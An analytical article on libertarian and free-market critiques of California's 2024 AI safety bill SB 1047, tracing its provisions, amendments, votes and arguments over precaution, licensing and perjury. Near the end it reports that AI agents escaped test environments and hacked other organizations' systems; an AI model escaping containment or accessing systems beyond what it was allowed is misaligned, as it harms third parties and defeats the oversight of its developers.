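# Libertarian and Free-Market Critiques of California's SB 1047

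## What SB 1047 would have required, and who opposed it

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill about catastrophic harm from the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. Both houses of the legislature had passed it by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Because the bill never took effect, the dispute over it was about its wording, which legislators amended ten times.

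Other states that regulated AI in the same period focused mostly on its outputs. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler (2024) cites Utah, which required generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are synthetic, and Colorado, which required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 would have mainly regulated how the models themselves were built, and much of the free-market opposition started from that difference.

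### Large models and training compute

A large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, computers run enormous quantities of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights until the outputs improve. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes is called the training compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before anyone can test what the model does. Training compute therefore gave legislators a convenient, if crude, way to pick out the models that worried them.

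The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The smallest computing cluster covered by the bill's data-centre rules, capable of 10^20 operations a second, would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, and real training runs fall well short of that speed. A developer could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

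The most advanced models in June 2024 had been trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold, according to that month's staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The European Union had set its comparable threshold at 10^25 operations. Encode Justice told the committee that models large enough to meet the bill's threshold did not yet publicly exist, though it expected them soon.

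The original developer would also have kept some duties for "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned at a cost above $10 million but with too little compute to count as new covered models.

### What a developer would have had to do

Before training began, the developer had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by skilled and well-funded attackers such as state hackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and operation of models and derivatives under its control.

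The developer would then have had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, how it would test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, how those tests accounted for later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. A senior employee would be responsible for compliance, and the company would review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the Attorney General on request.

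SB 1047 would have let developers choose their own tests and safeguards, but required them to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. Kohler reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, considered this a light touch because the bill imposed no rigid design or testing rules. *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047*, from the Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank in Louisiana, objected that the bill did not make clear which processes would meet its standard. The enrolled text gave courts factors to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated its risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could not have been certain beforehand that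 it had done enough.

Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. The bill would have prohibited the release if an unreasonable risk remained.

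From 1 January 2026, the bill would also have required developers to have an independent auditor examine their compliance each year and to publish a redacted report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance to the Attorney General, with the first due within 30 days of release. The statement would have had to include an assessment of how likely the company's own protocol was to prove insufficient.

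Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred. Incidents could include theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, or unauthorised use of the model to cause a critical harm. An event would have qualified only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

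The bill would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that their company was breaking these rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers working on such risks, and the protection would have applied even when the model was too small for the bill to cover. Companies would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it a monthly update.

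SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters, such as cloud companies, to check their customers much as banks do. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using.

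The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits. A developer whose breach of the whistleblower rules also violated the state's Labor Code would have faced that code's penalty. Other violations by developers could have brought civil penalties only if they caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. The Attorney General could also have sought injunctions and damages, including punitive damages. From 2027, the existing Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds and audit rules, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The bill also provided for planning a public computing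 cluster, CalCompute, if the legislature later funded it.

### Critical harm

Nearly every duty in the bill referred back to one defined term. A "critical harm" was any of the following, where a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model conducts the attack or provides precise instructions for it;
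- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct results in death, great bodily injury or loss of property and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill gave no figure for "mass casualties", and the fourth item was open-ended. Most everyday complaints about AI, such as bias, fraud against individuals or lost jobs, still fell far outside the definition.

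Three exclusions further narrowed the bill's definition of critical harm. The first applied to harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. The second applied to harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause the harm. The third applied to harm that was neither caused nor materially enabled by the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

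Legislators arrived at the first exclusion through a series of revisions, because they struggled to define what a model must add to a harm before its developer becomes responsible. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version, in which a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee thought this too generous. They argued that a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. In June the committee replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information, though its staff conceded that their wording was flawed because information online might itself have come from another advanced AI. The enrolled text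 largely fixed this by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a covered model. It also changed "enabled" to "materially enabled", which restored some of the protection that developers had lost in June.

### Twelve texts and the votes on them

LegiScan's bill tracking page, *Bill Texts*, lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The table groups them by the changes that mattered most to the later argument.

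| Date of text (2024) | Main change |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Bill introduced, with a "positive safety determination" that developers could make before training |
| 20 March to 16 May | Five Senate versions; the March one covered models above 10^26 FLOP and others of similar performance |
| 5 June | First Assembly version; by now a $100 million cost floor, and a "limited duty exemption" in place of the safety determination |
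| 20 June | Exemption removed; audits compulsory from 2028; five-member board placed over the proposed Frontier Model Division |
| 3 July | Version from the Assembly Judiciary Committee, with which Wiener had agreed to rework enforcement and whistleblower terms |
| 19 and 22 August | Frontier Model Division dropped; "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance"; criminal penalty for perjury removed |
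| 3 September | Enrolled text, as both houses had passed it |

Some changes made the bill stricter for developers. The June version added compulsory audits starting in 2028, and the enrolled text has them start in 2026. Other changes made the bill more lenient and drew little notice. The March and June versions required developers who sold access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule, and barred them from unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive conduct in setting prices. The enrolled text contains neither rule.

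SB 1047 went through so many versions that a statement about it could be accurate in May and false in September. A fair assessment of a claim checks it first against the text in print on the day the critic made it, to see whether the critic read the bill correctly, and then against the enrolled text, to see whether the objection still applied to what reached the governor.

An example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, shows how the March and enrolled definitions could lead to different answers. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from a technology trade association, quotes it from a newspaper column that Ball wrote while the perjury penalty was still in the bill. In it, a hacker who writes malicious code but speaks broken English asks a chatbot for a polished email, then uses it to trick staff at a wastewater plant into revealing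 their passwords. Under the March definition, the test was whether the attack would have been significantly harder without a covered model. A good email might or might not have met that test, so Ball's worry had some basis. The enrolled definition of a cyberattack harm required the model to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it, and the chatbot in the example does neither. The attack could then have counted only under the open-ended fourth category, and only if it caused damage on a catastrophic scale.

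FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a record of every action on the bill, shows that the Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 on 29 August. News reports gave other figures for the Assembly vote. Ghaffary (2024), writing for Bloomberg that evening, reported 41 to 9, and CalMatters (2024) reported 48 to 15. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) confirms the 48 to 16 count, listing the members on each side by name. Bloomberg's figure was probably taken before all members had voted, since 41 votes is a bare majority of the 80-seat chamber.

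Resistance grew as the bill advanced. No one voted against it in the Senate committees in the spring. Assembly committees then approved it 8 to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in July and 11 to 3 in August. In the full Senate, votes against it rose from one in May to nine in August, even though legislators had softened several of the disputed provisions in between. The split did not follow party lines closely. Seven of the sixteen Assembly members who voted no were Democrats, and two Republicans voted yes.

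### The critics

Free-market critics were one part of a larger opposition. Kohler records that Google, Meta and OpenAI, which the bill would have regulated, opposed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also opposed it. A libertarian would reject some of Lofgren's reasons, since she wanted legislators to concentrate on misinformation, discrimination, environmental effects and job losses. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly building a start-up, warned that the bill would damage open-source and academic work.

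The ideological case against the bill came from think tanks and policy writers, and it drew on an old argument about new technology. Advocates of "permissionless innovation" hold that people should be free by default to build and sell new things, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. Under the opposing "precautionary principle", a technology should stay restricted until its makers have shown that it is safe. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is among the best-known defenders of permissionless innovation. In a passage that the Pelican Institute quotes, he criticized the bill's authors for "treating the very act of creating powerful computational systems as inherently risky". After the veto, Thierer wrote in R Street's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* that he hoped other states would not copy California's regulation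 of models and that he expected the federal government to keep the lead.

Ball's employer, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, belongs to the same tradition. Writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right institute with free-market views on economics, differed in tone. Will Rinehart called the bill "probably illegal" in *The Dispatch*, while Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, saw the debate as an encouraging sign that policymakers had started paying attention to AI. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, objected to open-ended liability for open-source developers. The International Center for Law & Economics and the American Consumer Institute signed a joint letter predicting a chilling effect on research.

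*Reason*, the main libertarian magazine in the United States, published *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* by Brian Chau, the executive director of Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group opposed to restrictions on AI. Chau warned of unintended consequences far beyond California. Because he wrote as the head of the group, the article is better evidence of its position than of the magazine's.

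Trade associations form a separate group because they speak for companies with money at stake. Accounts of the debate often list the Chamber of Progress alongside the think tanks, but it is a trade association, and it describes itself as centre-left. NetChoice is both an advocate for free enterprise online and a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. All nineteen outright opponents on the Assembly committee's June register were companies or business associations rather than think tanks. They included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and associations for land title insurers and suppliers of road barricades.

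Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups in return for shares, earn money when young technology companies grow. Investing alone would not have made either firm subject to the bill's duties for developers, but the bill could have lowered the value of their holdings if it discouraged founders or limited the powerful open models on which start-ups build.

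Open-source developers, who release models or tools for them that anyone may download and change, feared being held responsible for what strangers would do with their work. Jeremy Howard, the co-founder of Answer.AI and fast.ai, was prominent among them. The newsletter From the New World argued that companies would have to "fight and censor their own customers". Some of these opponents also had a commercial interest. IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a coalition that called the bill's requirements technically infeasible, and Meta was then the leading American company giving away large models.

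The Chamber of Progress collected many of these names on its campaign page. The page is useful for identifying opponents but is a poor guide to the bill's contents, because the group had an interest in the outcome and described provisions that legislators later removed. The two most prominent libertarian policy institutes in Washington, the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, appear on neither the page nor the June register. Their absence is weak evidence of where they stood, because R Street and Andreessen Horowitz, both firm opponents, are also missing from the register.

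## The objection that developers had to prove safety before training

Dean Ball attacked SB 1047 within days of its introduction in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that the bill would "apply the precautionary principle to all AI development" and effectively outlaw new open-source models, possibly nationwide, though he cautioned that he was not a lawyer.

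The essay is mostly a close reading of the bill. Ball's main complaint was that a developer had to judge whether a model was safe before training it. In his reading, anyone who signed a mistaken certificate would be guilty of perjury. He also thought the definition of a covered model would catch small companies, because it included models that performed as well as very large ones, and he suspected that fees for the new Frontier Model Division might amount to a tax on AI.

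### The positive safety determination

The bill as introduced required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or nearly had, what the bill called a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was, roughly, the ability to enable one of the catastrophes listed in the bill. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

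Ball doubted that anyone could prove a model safe before it existed. He wrote that developers can predict fairly well how a planned model will score on broad benchmarks, but not every specific thing it will be able to do, because new abilities often emerge during training. The danger also depends on the target's defenses, so to know how much damage a phishing email might do, a developer would have to know how well each piece of critical infrastructure guards against phishing. When Ball asked GPT-4 to write such an email for his wastewater example, it did so because the request looked like an ordinary notice about passwords. He added that Apple could not guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would never cause substantial harm.

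The introduced text offered a shortcut that Ball did not mention. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that already had one, or than a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Companies behind the leaders could have used this shortcut, since it required only a forecast of benchmark scores. Ball's point still holds for a company training the most capable model yet, because it would have had nothing to compare the model with.

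However, a developer did not need the determination in order to train. The bill set out a sequence for models that lacked one:

1. Before training, the developer had to meet nine conditions, including cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability, a written safety protocol and compliance with guidance from government, industry and standards bodies.
2. After training, it had to test the model, and it could make the determination then if the results allowed.
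3. If they did not, it could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, provided that no unreasonable risk of a critical harm remained.

Ball described this route in his essay, though he thought the process would take months or even years and leave such models "under the thumb of the State of California". He gave no basis for the time estimate.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, disputed Ball's account. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, he called the bill a good-faith effort that might have safety loopholes and might also overreach. He argued that a developer who could not show beforehand that a model would be safe only had to wait until after training to certify it. Ball answered in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* by quoting the passage that introduces the nine conditions and begins "Before initiating training". The last condition supports him, because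 it told developers not to start training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The bill therefore did require precautions before training, as Ball had said, but developers only had to judge that no unreasonable risk remained, which is much less than proving safety.

Later critics often overlooked this distinction. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said developers would have to "guarantee", before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. The Cannon Online's *The California Approach*, drawing on research from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the bill demanded an assurance of "zero possibility". The word "reasonably" rules out both readings. The introduced text faulted a determination only if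 the developer had missed reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. It counted a risk as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the US AI Safety Institute, had identified it by the time of release.

By the time the coalition wrote, legislators had also softened the provision. The bill's 16 April text renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so developers could skip it and accept the ordinary duties. The text also dropped standards-setting organizations from the list of bodies whose guidance developers had to follow, which partly met Ball's complaint that so many sources were bound to contradict one another. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would still have complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had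 met the other duties.

### The case for permissionless innovation

The principle of permissionless innovation underlay the argument about wording. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Adam Thierer's version of the principle makes an exception for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat.

One reason for this view is that caution causes losses that are hard to see. An article in Reason about state AI bills, which cites Thierer's criticism of SB 1047, quotes an argument against "trial without error". If the law makes it more expensive to try new things, people will try fewer of them, and hazards that a new technology might have reduced will continue to cause harm. The article says AI might bring faster development of medicines, autonomous driving and safer materials. On this view, legislators tend to give the losses from delay too little weight because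 nobody can identify, for example, the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier.

Thierer also argued that existing law already addresses much of the risk from AI. In his commentary for the R Street Institute after the veto, he wrote that regulation should address what a system does rather than its underlying capabilities. He pointed out that the federal regulators of aviation, drugs and road safety already oversee algorithms in their fields, and that injured people can sue. This argument works well for AI that companies build into a regulated product, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose model that helps someone make a pathogen, because no product regulator would have reason to examine the model before the attack.

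Ball argued from the history of the personal computer. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in April 2024, he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple if they had first had to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. In August, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he asked readers to imagine a similar bill in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh, that made manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm someone caused with a computer. He was sure that the computing industry would be worse today as a result.

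The imagined law is harsher than the bill Ball was criticizing, which by August required developers to take reasonable care. The comparison also depends on future AI resembling a computer in the ways that matter. Readers of Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* had argued over the same point in the comments. One wrote that chainsaw makers do not have to rule out the obvious ways of hurting someone with a chainsaw. Another replied that the law forbids the sale of bazookas because of what buyers might do.

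Ball admitted that AI might be nothing like the computer, and his August essay relies less on that comparison than on a rule about evidence. He wrote that policy "should react to known facts", not to guesses, including his own. He considered a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, to be some evidence, but far from enough. Ball thought it fair to hold SB 1047's supporters to a high burden of proof because the bill would change the conditions under which the software industry had grown, and might be only the first such step.

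Ball also said he would change his mind if AI became so dangerous that releasing it without extensive testing was wildly irresponsible, and a large company chose to release it anyway. He conceded that something like the amended SB 1047 would then be among the lightest ways of reducing the danger. Ball and the bill's supporters therefore disagreed mainly about whether the danger was close enough to act on, and less about what a sensible law would contain.

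The Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren shared the free-market critics' objection to regulating on speculation. In an August letter to Wiener, available from the House Science Committee Democrats, she criticized the bill for concentrating on "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks".

### Why supporters would not wait

Supporters answered that by the time anyone could demonstrate a catastrophic risk to Ball's standard, it would be too late to prevent the catastrophe. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action made this argument at a town hall with Wiener shortly before the June amendments. According to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, Kagan agreed with the critics that everything on the bill's list was already illegal, but argued that the law would not stop a terrorist group planning mass murder and that prosecuting its members afterwards would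 not help the people they had killed.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a similar argument from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The center gave three reasons for regulating in anticipation: AI advances faster than legislatures act, developers cannot easily predict how a new system will perform on specific tasks, and models spread quickly once they exist. The center thus treated the unpredictability of new models as a reason to take precautions, whereas Ball had used it to argue that developers could not certify safety in advance.

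In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hinton recalled that 40 years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. In August he joined Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in a letter to lawmakers. The four called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation of AI, as Pillay and Booth (2024) reported in *TIME*. Their warning was about the next generation of systems, so it was the kind of forecast that Ball had said should not decide policy.

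The dilemma came up again in 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 53. The committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, which warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jumped suddenly. Such arguments explain why a legislature might act early, but not whether a particular measure would work, so a supporter of SB 1047 still had to explain why protocols and tests would prevent a catastrophe.

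In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on 20 May 2024, Wiener wrote that the large developers were already running tests that would substantially meet the bill's requirements, and that a law would stop them from cutting corners as competition grew. He also appealed to people who wanted AI to succeed commercially. He argued that one collision had damaged trust in the self-driving car company Cruise so badly that it had to cease operations, and that a catastrophe might do the same to AI as a whole.

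### Whether the bill required a licence

Critics who spoke of the precautionary principle often also said that developers would need the state's permission. R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* described a system of "requiring permission from the state at every turn", in which models were treated as dangerous until someone certified otherwise. Wiener repeatedly denied that developers would need permission. In his May letter, he listed a state licence among the proposals he had personally rejected. In his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he repeated that developers would need no licence or permission to train or release a model. At the town hall, he said he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train.

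The bill's text mostly supports Wiener. Developers had to file certificates and protocols with the Frontier Model Division, but the division had no power to approve or refuse a model before training. The June amendments came closest to a licence, because from 2028 they would have required developers to get a certificate of compliance from a private auditor accredited by the division before using or releasing a covered model. R Street's article discusses the division's power to adjust the compute threshold, which the same amendments introduced, so its remark about certification had some basis in the bill at that time, but its claim about permission at every turn had none. The enrolled text kept the annual audits and dropped the requirement for a certificate before release.

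Wiener also overstated his case. He wrote in May that SB 1047 "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models", but the bill told developers to refrain from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. In June, staff of the Assembly privacy committee cited a dictionary to point out that "refrain" arguably meant only that a developer should try its best not to release a dangerous model. The committee replaced the word with a plain prohibition. In his July letter, Wiener made the narrower and more accurate claim that the bill did not ban models above a certain size.

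### The "catch-22" and the end of the exemption

The California Chamber of Commerce took the objection about timing further than Ball had. It told the Assembly privacy committee that a developer could not train a model before claiming the exemption, but could not claim the exemption without testing the model, which required training it first. The Chamber wrote that this put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all.

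The committee's staff quoted the passage at length in their June analysis. They agreed that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing, and said the Chamber had explained why developers were in an impossible position.

The Chamber's conclusion does not follow from the bill. The exemption released a developer from duties, but a developer without it could still train the model under those duties and test it afterwards. The committee's mark-up points to this route. The definition it struck out refers to exemptions under subdivision (a) or (c), which in the introduced text were the provisions for determinations before and after training. The Chamber was right that a frontier developer could hardly ever claim the exemption before training, but that did not make training illegal.

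Staff also had a reason for removing the exemption that was unrelated to the Chamber's complaint. The bill was based on the assumption that models trained with more than a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, so staff thought it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. The committee removed the exemption in the amendments of 20 June. Under the amended bill, every developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety protocol before training and assess the model before release, even if it expected the model to be harmless.

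Removing the exemption that the Chamber and the coalition of think tanks had attacked ended any need to certify that a model would be harmless before training it. But this was a poor result for the Chamber, because the exemption had been the only way for a developer of a covered model to avoid most of the bill's requirements. Companies training large models slightly less capable than the leading ones lost the most, since they could have qualified by comparing their models with earlier ones.

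### How precautionary the final bill was

The enrolled text no longer required developers to rule out hazardous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would ever have to "prove" anything under the final version, because it required only reasonable care. He was right about the standard, though developers would still have had to show how they met it through a protocol, test records and audits.

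The rule against starting to train a model at unreasonable risk was also gone from the California Legislature's enrolled text. The text still required precautions before training, but its prohibition applied only to release and to uses beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that suspected its next model might be dangerous could therefore have trained it, kept it secure, and studied it. Ball's February claim that the bill imposed precaution before training was still true of the paperwork and security requirements, but no longer of the decision whether to train.

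One change to the courts' powers made the bill more precautionary. Under the introduced text, a judge could issue an injunction or order a developer to delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled text kept a similar condition for the large civil penalties but not for injunctions. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a court to block a release before any harm occurred, on the ground that it carried an unreasonable risk. The state would still have had to persuade the judge, whereas a strict precautionary rule would require the developer to establish that the model was safe.

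The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive. A strict precautionary rule keeps a product off the market until someone resolves the doubt. Under SB 1047, whether a developer could release the model would have depended on whether releasing it despite the doubt was an unreasonable risk, and the bill gave no formula for deciding that. Ball's complaint in August that the bill required developers to meet safety standards that "simply do not exist" is somewhat persuasive here. Wiener had replied to similar worries in May that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology was already developing them.

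### "The stuff of science fiction"

Ball made his sharpest remark about speculative harms in his April 2024 message to Marginal Revolution. He wrote that the bill referred to hypothetical models that broke the law autonomously and caused "tens of millions in damage", and to model weights that "escape" from data centres. He called this "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". The bill's threshold for autonomous conduct was in fact $500 million, at least five times his figure. The mistake weakened his argument, because damage on the larger scale was harder to imagine.

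When Ball wrote, both sides agreed that no existing model had the capabilities the bill was concerned with. Wiener wrote in his open letter that current models lacked them, that the next generation probably would too, and that frontier models might never acquire them. If they never did, he wrote, developers would have little to do beyond testing.

According to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed by December 2026 that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Nothing in the reports suggests mass casualties or damage near $500 million, so the incidents fall well short of a critical harm.

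They weaken half of Ball's remark. Agents hacked into another organization's systems, which would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, without causing the level of damage that the bill required. The other half, about escaping weights, holds up better, because an agent that gets out of a test environment can act on outside computers while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Such an event might still have counted as a reportable safety incident under the enrolled text if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

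The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for either side. SB 1047 dealt with events that its supporters expected to be rare, so both cautious and relaxed forecasters might have predicted two years without one. The incidents are better evidence on the narrower question Ball raised in August 2024 of whether there were yet any known facts for policymakers to respond to.

Ball had promised to update his views if new evidence appeared, and he did so before most of these disclosures. He supported SB 53 in 2025 after being impressed by new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He has since announced, in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he is joining OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team.

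## The claim that developers could go to prison

Until August 2024, SB 1047 required developers to sign some filings under penalty of perjury. Some critics took this to mean that an honest mistake about a model could be a crime. Others said only that the bill carried some criminal liability, which was true.

Dean Ball made the stronger claim first, writing in his February essay in Hyperdimensional that a developer "who is wrong about their model's safety would be guilty of a felony", whether or not that person had any part in the harm. He presumed the guilty person would be whoever signed the paperwork. Y Combinator made much the same claim in a letter that roughly 140 AI start-ups also signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes its warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

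The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes a critic's claim that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". The division could advise the Attorney General about possible violations, but it had no power to arrest or prosecute anyone.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) began with a narrower claim in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, which included an interview with one of its partners, Anjney Midha (2024), and was published on 19 June. The introduction correctly said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the division could mean jail for perjury. The interviewer then said that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers", which was true but omitted that the criminal liability was for lying. Midha replied as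 if developers would be criminally liable "when downstream users do something bad", which was Y Combinator's claim, and said that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI.

A free-market coalition also mentioned criminal liability in June. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that the bill's mix of precaution and liability, "both criminal and civil", did not suit open-source software.

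### What developers would have had to swear

The California Legislature's text of 8 April required a developer that made a positive safety determination before training to send the division a certification under penalty of perjury "that specifies the basis for that conclusion". The signer would have sworn to the reasons for thinking the model safe, not to its safety. If the determination proved unreasonable, the developer became subject to the bill's other duties again, but the text did not make the error itself a crime. It also excused good-faith errors that the developer promptly reported.

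A week later, legislators extended the penalty of perjury to a second document, the annual certification of compliance that a senior officer had to sign (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the limited duty exemption and the certification attached to it, but the annual certification remained.

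That summer's argument was therefore about the annual certification, in which the officer had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Both answers were estimates, so critics had reason to ask what would happen to an officer who got one wrong.

### What counts as perjury in California

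California's judges use a standard instruction to explain the crime to juries, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025). For a written certification, the prosecution has to prove all of the following:

1. The defendant certified something under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law permits such a certification.
2. The defendant willfully stated that the information was true while knowing that it was false.
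3. The information was material, meaning that it mattered to the purpose of the document.
4. The defendant knew that the certification was under penalty of perjury.
5. The defendant intended to certify falsely.
6. The defendant signed the document and delivered it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true.

A wrong forecast made in good faith does not meet the second and fifth requirements. Under the instruction, jurors must acquit anyone who actually believed the statement, even mistakenly, a rule the Judicial Council traces to an 1898 case. Under Section 118 of the California Penal Code, a prosecutor cannot prove a statement false solely through the contradicting testimony of one other person. A conviction carries a sentence of two, three or four years under Section 126 of the California Penal Code (2024).

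Suppose a chief technology officer certifies that the company's tests found no sign that its model could help someone make a pathogen, and a terrorist later makes one with the model's help. The certification was not perjury if the officer reported the tests accurately and believed it was true, regardless of how many people died. It would have been perjury if the officer had seen a test showing the dangerous capability and certified that the tests had found nothing.

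Ball and Y Combinator were therefore wrong about the law even before any amendment. Perjury already required a knowing falsehood when Ball wrote in February, and SB 1047 did not propose to change that.

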